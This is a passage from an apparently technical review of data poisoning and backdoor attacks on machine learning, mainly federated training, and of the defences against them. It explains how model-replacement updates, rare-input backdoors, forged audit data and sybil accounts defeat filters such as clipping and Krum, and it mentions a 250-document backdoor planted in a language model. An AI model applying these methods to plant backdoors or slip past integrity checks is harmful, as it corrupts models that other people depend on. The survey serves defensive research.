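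Trainers often combine data from several suppliers and shuffle them, so each batch mixes suppliers in random order. This is a problem for a Merkle tree, which needs a fixed order. Sentry instead uses lattice hashing, which adds digests together. If three examples have digests of 5, 9 and 4, and sums wrap around at 16, the total is 2 in any order. Sentry's real digests are 64 bytes long. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and, after the last batch, checks it against the total that the supplier signed.

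Gan and Ghodsi tested this on CIFAR-10 and on HellaSwag, a collection of about 40,000 short texts, with the data divided among 16 suppliers. With 32 examples per batch, verification took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the images and 5% of the time for the texts. On an ordinary processor, it took 41% and 76%. Increasing the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 made verification about 15% slower. These percentages exclude training time, so the effect on a whole training run should be smaller.

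Since the comparison comes after the last batch, the model has already trained on the altered data by the time Sentry detects a problem, and the trainer has to discard that work. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the suppliers who sign the data are secure, so the system doesn't cover a supplier that signs poisoned data.

### Provenance records

Provenance records are meant to show where a dataset's examples came from and who cleaned and labelled them, which a signature on the finished dataset does not show. The C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for such records that began with photographs and videos. Its records, called Content Credentials, contain a file's hash, statements about the file, and a signature.

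C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply content credentials to datasets. A photograph can carry its credential inside the file, but most datasets are text or binary files with no room for one, so the credential goes into a separate "sidecar" file that links to the data. For a dataset with many files, a top-level credential lists each file as an ingredient or gives a table of the files' addresses and hashes. Credentials can also cover the split between training and test data, since an attacker could tamper with the split instead of the examples.

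A model can also have a credential that lists its ingredients. For a fine-tuned model, these are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each of which may have ingredients of its own. The lists are most useful after someone discovers poisoned data, because they show which models were trained on it.

The arrangement works only if the entries are honest and the hash function is secure. SHA-1, an old hash function, appears in one example in the C2PA guidance, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A supplier able to do this could submit a clean file for inspection and then deliver a poisoned one with the same digest.

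### Screening the content

The methods described so far do not help with data that were false from the beginning. Similarly, Sherman (2025) writes in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, that ordinary computer security measures such as access controls and encryption do not deal with poisoning, which requires filtering the data.

The simplest filters remove outliers, examples that differ greatly from the rest. But clean data contain outliers too. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the Melbourne recordings, so a filter that removed the most unusual 3% might discard many of them and cause the damage the attacker intended.

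A more specialised method, spectral signatures, looks for the trace that a backdoor trigger leaves inside a model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) credits it to Tran and colleagues, who developed it for images. It works like this:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the numbers that an inner layer of the model produces for each, known as its representation.
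3. Calculate the average representation and find the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction, and flag those with extreme scores.
5. Do the same for every other label.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), which applies the method in a federated setting, writes the score of example $j$ as

$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^\top v_1,$$

where $h_j$ is its representation, $\bar h$ is the average for the class and $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variation.

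The method relies on the poisoned examples sharing a trigger that the model has learned to recognise. Suppose ten pictures are labelled "dog" and two of them contain the trigger. In the direction that corresponds to the trigger, the clean pictures have a value of 0 and the poisoned ones 10. Subtracting the average, 2, gives the clean pictures a score of −2 and the poisoned ones 8, so the poisoned ones stand out. If five of the ten contain the trigger, the scores are −5 and 5, and neither group stands out.

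Very small amounts of poison are also hard to find. In this example, a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ adds $100\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ to the variance in the trigger's direction. That is 16 if a fifth of the pictures are poisoned but only 0.1 if one in a thousand is. In the second case, if the pictures also differ in brightness with a variance of 4, the method will detect the brightness and miss the trigger. The poison in the 250-document experiment was far rarer than one in a thousand, and ordinary pretraining text has no class labels to group it by.

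*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines spectral signatures with a second method, which clusters the representations in each class and flags a suspiciously small cluster. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the clustering detected none of the poisoned images. The spectral score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper doesn't explain these results. If the 10% refers to the whole dataset and all the poisoned images had the same label, they would have made up about half of that class, as in the example with five pictures out of ten. The tests also included no poison designed to evade these detectors, so a capable attacker might do even better.

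### Committing to data that nobody else may see

All these screening methods require access to the examples, which a hospital in a federation cannot give. It can, however, commit to its data, which is much like leaving them with a notary in a sealed envelope. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as "hiding", meaning that the data stay secret until their owner reveals them, and "binding", meaning that the owner cannot change them in the meantime.

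An ordinary hash is binding, but anyone who suspects that a particular record is in the dataset can hash that record and look for a match. To prevent this, the hospital adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and publishes the root. It can later show an auditor a single record and prove that it was included, without revealing the others.

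The commitment prevents the hospital from passing off different data as the original, but it does not prove that the data are accurate, or even that the hospital trained on them.

### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the question of what a model trained on. They define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier that a given dataset produced a given model. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the entire training run would be too expensive, so the verifier uses cheaper tests:

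- **Fixed randomness.** A hash of the dataset determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. If the trainer changes a single bit of the data, the order changes completely, so the trainer cannot easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
- **Memorisation.** A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. The verifier takes a small sample from each stretch of data and checks that this effect peaks at the checkpoint right after it.
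- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats short stretches of the training that look suspicious and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Testing 1% of the examples took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. The memorisation test could detect that a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch, but it could not detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Large additions did produce an unusually big change between two checkpoints, which retraining then confirmed.

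These tests miss small additions of data, and Choi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The smallest addition in their experiments was 5% of one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor were a much smaller addition, with about 420,000 tokens in total, less than a single batch in this training run.

The verifier must also see the training data, which rules the method out for most federations. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models made of decision trees, explains that a proof of training guarantees that the trainer knows a dataset matching the commitment and that the stated algorithm turns that dataset into the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025)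 adds rules about which data are admissible, so the proof fails if the trainer swaps in an example that breaks them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor request any calculation on the committed data and get the answer with a proof. In principle, an auditor could use it to screen data without seeing them.

Proving every step of a training run can take too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that pace, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues proposed an easier proof, in which the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The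 main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But this proof does not cover the training data, and a model with a backdoor will score normally on texts without the trigger.

Even a complete proof of training would not show whether the training data were forged. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, forged training data so that a model honestly trained on them passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but was less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The attack works if the trainer knows the audit questions in advance. The researchers judged six of nine recent certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes forged datasets from its threat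 model.

### Auditing clients in a federation

Two systems adapt these ideas to federated learning with less computation. In *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), clients pay a deposit and commit to their data before training starts, then commit to their gradient in each round. A committee picks some of these gradients at random and recalculates them, using a form of cryptography that lets its members compute jointly on data none of them can read. The results never match exactly, because the committee's arithmetic rounds numbers differently from a client's GPU. *OPFL* therefore measures in advance how large the differences are for honest clients and rejects any gradient outside that range, in which case the client loses its deposit.

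In the attack tests, the committee checked every gradient, and no attack succeeded. In practice, it would check only a sample. Checking 1% was about 99 times faster than doing all the training under this cryptography, but a client that cheats once then has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it cheats in 100 rounds, the committee has a 63% chance of catching it at least once. The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating despite these odds.

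These tests included label flipping, although Su and colleagues say that their system does not address data poisoning. The committee can catch a client that commits to correct labels and then trains on false ones, but it will pass a client that commits to false labels and trains on them as instructed.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd et al., 2024) relies on hardware instead. Each client runs its programs in a protected part of its computer, which signs a record after every step containing hashes of the input data, the program and the result. An auditor can link these records to trace the final model back to the original data. This slowed training by less than 12%, although the prototype is slightly less secure than the full design, which would require changes to the chip's firmware.

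Such records can show that a client ran an agreed screening program on its private data and did not replace the data partway through training. This lets the client screen its data locally without revealing them to anyone else. The method still has all the weaknesses of screening, and a client that knows the program can design poisoned data that will pass.

### Official guidance and law

The most detailed official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 together with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is guidance and binds nobody. It asks organisations to:

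- hash their data, and discard downloads that do not match the curator's hashes;
- sign the original dataset, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version, using methods that should withstand quantum computers;
- record the data's origin and every change in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits;
- check the data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting them, and consider requiring suppliers to certify that they contain no known compromised data;
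- stop training and investigate if the stored data fail verification.

Data collected from the web often have no trusted original to hash, so the guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. It advises organisations that cannot check such data not to use them. The agencies call filtering out poison at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no precise method for it.

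The guidance recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, the 250-document experiment showed that this offers little protection against backdoors, though it may still help against label flipping.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and consider where it came from. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act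 calls data poisoning, and on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or any particular filter.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

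## Poisoning by participants in federated training

A federated server usually cannot screen its clients' data, so a dishonest client can train on false labels or send a fabricated update. Much of what researchers know about the damage goes back to a 2020 experiment on label flipping and a 2018 experiment on backdoors.

### Label flipping by a few clients

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues studied attackers who could only relabel their own examples and needed no knowledge of the model or of other participants' data.

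They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, evenly among 50 clients. The server picked five clients per round for 200 rounds. In one series of experiments, the malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. These are the average results of ten runs:

| Malicious clients, out of 50 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of source-class recall, in percentage points | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

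Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs. With twenty malicious clients it recognised none, although 60% of the dog pictures in the federation still had the right label. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing 69 points in one of ten classes would by itself lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but a model that labels more images as cats also gets more of the real cats right. With five malicious clients, recall for cats rose by 3 points, and the other eight classes barely changed.

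Relabelling did less damage on Fashion-MNIST. With 15 malicious clients relabelling coats as shirts, the model still recognised 58.2% of the coats, compared with 19.7% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 attack. The most vulnerable pair of classes was hard to predict. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds usually did more damage.

When the attackers stopped before round 75, the model recovered and ended up about as good as a clean one. When they started at round 75, the damage depended mostly on which clients took part in the last few rounds. If the final round included at least one malicious client, source-class recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. With five malicious clients among 50, a random draw of five includes at least one of them 42% of the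 time.

A server could therefore undo much of this damage by ending training with a few rounds of clients it trusts. But attackers can improve their chances of selection. Google's keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker who keeps phones plugged in all day is available when many honest users are not. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by making the server favour malicious clients in the later rounds. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, recall could fall by more than 20 points.

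### Why the last layer reveals label flipping

The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, and each output has its own parameters. These parameters multiply the features that the earlier layers have extracted from the picture, and the model turns the results into probabilities. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, write out the gradient for a model that consists of such a layer alone, and the same formula holds for the last layer of a deeper network. For an example with features $h$, the gradient for the parameters of class $j$ is

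$$(p_j - t_j)\,h,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$, and $t_j$ is 1 if the label is $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model sees a picture of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "ship" 0.1. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so, leaving out the learning rate, they change as follows:

| Output | Change if the label is "dog" | Change if the label is "cat" |
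|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.3 h | −0.7 h |
| Cat | −0.2 h | +0.8 h |
| Ship | −0.1 h | −0.1 h |

The false label reverses the direction of the change for "dog" and "cat" and makes no difference to "ship". In the earlier layers, its effect is harder to find because it spreads over parameters shared by all classes. The effect in the last layer becomes clearer as the model improves. Once the model gives this picture a 0.99 probability of being a dog, the correct label moves the "dog" parameters by only 0.01 h, while the false one moves them by −0.99 h.

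Tolpegin and colleagues based a detection method on this trace:

1. For each client in each round, subtract the global model from the client's model.
2. Keep only the parameters that belong to the output for the suspected source class.
3. Put the results from many rounds on a common scale and reduce each to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
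4. Plot the points and look for a separate cluster.

If the class under attack is unknown, the server can repeat this for every class. In the plots, malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster even when only one client in 50 was malicious.

However, Tolpegin and colleagues judged the separation by eye and did not report how often the method would flag an honest client. Each plot also combined updates from 190 rounds, so a server would have much less data early in training. The biggest limitation is that the clients' data were IID. When data are not IID, an honest client may have no examples of dogs. Its updates would also push the "dog" output down, because $t_j$ for "dog" is 0 in all its examples. The push is weak if the model rarely mistakes other things for dogs, but it is in the same direction as a label flipper's.

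### Replacing the whole model

Two years earlier, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) examined a stronger attacker, who can send any update. The paper introduced the term "model poisoning" for such attacks and called its own version "model replacement".

This attack exploits plain averaging. If a server averages ten clients equally, each update counts for a tenth, so an update multiplied by ten affects the average as if the original were the only update. Late in training, honest clients can do little to counter this because their updates are small and largely cancel out. Suppose nine honest updates for one parameter add up to 0.2, and the attacker multiplies an update of 1 by ten and sends 10. The mean is 1.02, almost the same as the attacker's original update. If this happens for every parameter, the new global model is practically the attacker's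 own, which can do the main task well and also contain a backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with semantic backdoors on two tasks. The first was classifying CIFAR-10 images, which were divided unevenly among 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. The second task was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 users of the discussion site Reddit, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular word after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

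With model replacement, one malicious client in a single round was enough to raise backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to plant the backdoor. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients in the image task worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, model replacement needed eight users to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many. The paper gives the number as 400 users in its introduction and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,080, in its results.

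How long a backdoor lasted depended on when it entered the model and how unusual its trigger was. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Even a fairly weak backdoor triggered by a common phrase remained effective for more than 20 rounds. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, probably because the honest clients' pictures were more similar to the green cars. Rare phrases also make better triggers in word prediction because most of the parameters belong to individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own posts.

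Some conditions favoured the attacker. Only malicious clients had training pictures with the backdoor feature, and the image tests used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three pictures. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than slower attacks, because it assumes a more powerful attacker.

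### Limiting the length of updates

Limiting the size of updates is the obvious defence against an attack that depends on an oversized one. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each person was one client, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read the 7s of certain writers as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted kind.

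The defence, called norm clipping, shortens any update that is longer than a limit $M$. The server replaces each update $\Delta$ with

$$\frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta \rVert / M)}.$$

An update longer than the limit $M$ shrinks to length $M$ but keeps its direction, while other updates stay the same. If $M = 5$, for example, the update (300, 400) becomes (3, 4).

In most rounds, at least 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even though one attacker took part in every round and knew the limit. The attacker must multiply the intended change by 30 to offset averaging with 29 other updates, so under this limit the backdoored model can be at most 0.1 from the current one. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but helped when the server also added a little random noise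 to the model. Even without a defence, the attack was less effective when the attackers controlled less than 1% of the clients.

Clipping has worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test with Reddit comments and found that three backdoors still had accuracies of about 60% to 70% with a clipping limit of 10. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by mood, a limit of 15 left the backdoor with an accuracy of about 43%, and adding noise reduced this to 35%.

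These limits are hard to compare because the normal length of an update differs from task to task, and Sun and colleagues offer no rule for choosing a limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping with noise, using 1,000 clients per round. Their attack still worked for some phrases if at least 50 of those clients were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it made the model noticeably worse at its main task.

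### Backdoors on rare inputs

Clipping worked in the digit test partly because honest clients kept repairing the model by training it on correctly labelled 7s. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, therefore chose inputs that honest clients almost never have. They trained models to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, to read 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and to classify favourable tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

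Such backdoors worked when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. Norm clipping did not stop them in tests where one attacker took part every ten rounds. Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but small changes add up over many rounds if no honest client has data that would reverse them. The backdoors were weaker when honest clients had some of the rare examples with correct labels, but they still worked fairly well when honest clients had half of those examples.

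Attackers who only poisoned their data got past clipping, but in the aeroplane test they failed against Krum, a filter that selects the update closest to its neighbours. Attackers who also kept their updates close to the global model got past every defence tested, including Krum. Krum also excluded honest clients whose data could have repaired the model. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates.

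Wang and colleagues also proved that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A method that works on most real models is still possible.

### Whether data or model poisoning is stronger

In the 2018 experiment, model poisoning was far more powerful than data poisoning. Work since 2025 has found that the difference depends on what the attacker can see, how the server combines updates and how often the attacker takes part.

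Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that arbitrary updates can harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data can. Earlier theory had found the two about equally harmful to how well a model fits its training data. The proof concerns stability, meaning how little the finished model's loss changes if one honest training example is replaced. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, poisoned data worsen stability by an amount of order $f/(n-f)$, and arbitrary updates worsen it by at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$.

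With 40 malicious clients out of 100, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. With 49, they are 0.96 and 4.95. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only their growth can be compared. As the malicious share approaches half, the first stays below 1 while the second grows without limit. The difference arises because a data poisoner has to choose a dataset before training starts, while an attacker who can send any update can watch the honest updates and react to a tiny change in them.

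The lower bound for arbitrary updates requires at least a third of the clients to be malicious. It also applies to one robust aggregation rule and to convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the theorem has little bearing on a federation in which 1% of clients are malicious.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi showed that data poisoning can do nearly as much damage as model poisoning if the attacker is well informed. Their attacker can only flip labels, but sees all the gradients and chooses the most damaging flips in every round. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with servers that used two common robust aggregation rules. The damage to overall accuracy approached that of "A Little Is Enough", a well-known model-poisoning attack, while random flips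 did less harm. The result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that a data poisoner cannot change the dataset during training. Giving the attacker all the gradients is a demanding assumption, because an ordinary client does not see those of other clients.

A false label can produce a very large last-layer gradient only if the features are very large, because $p_j - t_j$ in the last-layer formula always lies between −1 and 1. This limit makes label flipping harder for robust rules to detect, but it also makes a plain average less vulnerable to it. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if attackers can only poison labels and the clients' data differ enough, no rule can beat the plain mean by more than a constant factor. In its experiments, robust rules did not always do better than the mean. A rule that discounts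 unusual updates also loses useful information from honest clients whose updates are unusual.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that averaging can dilute false labels until they have little effect. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this for simple label flipping, which succeeded 26.6% of the time on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, averaged over many defences. But a simple backdoor planted through data alone succeeded about 74% of the time on both datasets. Model replacement, which Zhang and colleagues found needed careful tuning, succeeded 57% to 58% of the time.

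Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the opposite, probably in part because clients participated less often. In the benchmark, every client took part in every round, so the attackers could keep renewing a backdoor that honest training would otherwise erase. In their 2018 image task, the server picked only ten of 100 clients each round. Data poisoning may therefore be a more serious threat among a few hospitals that always train together than among millions of phones, where an attacker may get only one chance.

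## Filtering updates by comparing clients

A server that cannot see its clients' data can judge an update only by comparing it with other clients' updates, the same client's earlier updates, or an update the server has computed itself. Sameera and colleagues tested GShield against four established methods: the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME. FLAME and two other well-known filters, FoolsGold and FLTrust, also use GShield's main measure, cosine similarity.

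### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest methods treat each parameter separately. To take the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that the clients sent for one parameter, keeps the middle one, and does the same for every other parameter. For the trimmed mean, it removes the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $n$ clients, and $U_j$ standing for the values of parameter $j$ that remain after trimming, the two rules are

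$$g_j = \operatorname{median}(x_{1j},\dots,x_{nj}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{x\in U_j} x .$$

In the earlier five-client example, the values were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −6, and their mean was −0.4. The median is 1.0. Trimming one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, whose mean is about 0.97. Neither result would change if the attacker had sent −6,000 instead of −6.

The median stays within the honest clients' range as long as they are in the majority. If the client that sent 1.1 also switched to −6, the median would be 0.9, but a third −6 would make it −6. The trimmed mean also requires that fewer than half the clients be attackers, and the server must trim at least one value per attacker from each end. With two attackers and only one value trimmed from each end, the trimmed mean would be −1.37. To use it, the server therefore has to guess the number of attackers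 in advance.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate such rules can be if all clients draw their data from the same source. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' term for a participant that may send anything at all.) Suppose each of $n$ clients has $s$ examples and $f$ clients are malicious. For losses shaped like a bowl, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

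$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The trimmed mean achieves this, apart from minor factors, and so does the median if each client has enough data. Adding clients reduces the second term but not the first, which comes from the attackers. If 10% of clients are malicious, the two terms are equal at 100 clients, and the first is ten times the second at 10,000.

### Krum

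Taking the median of each parameter can produce a combination of values that no client sent. Krum, introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), instead selects one client's entire update.

A server could choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat this rule. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends −100, and the other sends −24.25, the average of those four. The server would choose −24.25 because its total is about 7,650, while every honest update is so far from −100 that its total is above 10,800.

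Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. If the server expects at most $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains only the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, and selects the update with the lowest score. In the five-client example with $f = 1$, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. Both clients that sent 1.0 score 0.01 and the attacker scores about 97, so Krum returns 1.0.

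The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows one attacker among five clients or 11 among 25. It also assumes that honest updates are random samples around the same true gradient. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly modified Krum that needs only $f < n/2$. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

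times the variance of the honest updates. With 100 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for 10 attackers, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49. The guarantee therefore weakens sharply near one half, and it also weakens when honest clients disagree, because their variance is then larger.

Using one update per round wastes the work of all the other clients. Multi-Krum, the more common version in practice, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. No one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic cases.

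### FoolsGold

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) is about sybils, fake accounts that one attacker controls. An attacker who can open accounts freely can exceed any limit on the share of malicious clients. In the paper's example, ten honest clients each held pictures of one digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. One malicious client reduced the model's accuracy on 1s from 96.5% to 60.7%, and two reduced it to zero.

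FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar. Honest clients have different data, while sybils with a common goal keep pushing the model in the same direction. For each client, the server adds up all the updates so far to get a total $H_i$, and then calculates a weight:

$$v_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.1 with an honest client, each sybil gets a weight of 0.05 and the honest client gets 0.9. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes the others towards 0 or 1, which leaves the sybils with 0 and the honest client with 1. A further correction, called pardoning, reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.

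The method has no upper limit on the number of attackers, and in one test it stopped 990 sybils in a federation with only ten honest clients. But it assumes that at least one honest client has examples of each class, and it did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by their similarity to each other. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a method designed for small numbers of attackers. In large federations, the method also needs a lot of storage and computation, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out, because the server has to store a history for every client and compare every pair. There are 1,225 pairs among 50 clients and about 12.5 million among 5,000.

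### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined a filter with clipping and noise to remove backdoors:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of clients' contributions, using 1 minus their cosine similarity. A clustering program, HDBSCAN, looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the server rejects everyone outside it.
2. The server takes the median length of all the updates and shortens any accepted update that is longer.
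3. It averages the accepted updates and adds random noise in proportion to that median length.

Some earlier filters divided the clients into two clusters and rejected the smaller one. This discards honest clients when nobody is attacking. If attackers pursue several different goals at once, some of them may also end up in the larger cluster and be accepted. FLAME can accept every client, or reject any number of separate groups as long as they are in the minority.

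Using the median update length as the clipping limit solves a problem that Sun and colleagues left open, because the limit adjusts to the task and the stage of training. If the updates have lengths of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40, the limit is 2.

FLAME requires most clients to be honest. Nguyen and colleagues say that no filter can catch every poisoned update, because attackers control both the direction and the length of their updates. The clustering is meant to remove the most harmful updates, and the added noise is meant to erase the effect of the rest. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a certain amount of noise is enough for linear models, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

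### Whether similarity is suspicious

Krum and FLAME favour updates that lie close together, while FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that are too alike. Suppose three of ten clients send nearly identical updates. These clients may be three hospitals with similar patients or three accounts belonging to one attacker. Either way, Krum is more likely to select one of the three updates because they have close neighbours, and FoolsGold would reduce their weights to almost nothing.

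Which approach works better depends on how much honest clients differ. When each honest client had data for only one digit, the honest updates were far apart and the sybils' updates were close together. Multi-Krum then removed honest clients, even though Fung and colleagues had given it the exact number of sybils, and it failed once sybils made up more than 33% of the federation. Krum's theorem allows for nearly 50%, but only when clients have similar data.

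An attack by five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time against FoolsGold, even when the honest clients had similar data, each with a random sample of all classes. The honest clients' updates were still less alike than the sybils' because honest clients train on different random batches. However, attackers can disguise their similarity, for instance by adding noise that differs between accounts but cancels out in the sum.

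### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid this choice by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round, the server trains on these data and uses the resulting update, $g_0$, as the standard of comparison. Each client's update $g_i$ gets a trust score

$$T_i = \max(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)),$$

and the server combines the updates as

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i .$$

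The fraction scales every update to the length of the server's. Suppose the server's update is (3, 4) and three clients send (4, 3), (300, 400) and (−3, −4). Their trust scores are 0.96, 1 and 0. The server shortens (300, 400) to (3, 4), gives (−3, −4) no weight, and gets a weighted average of about (3.49, 3.51).

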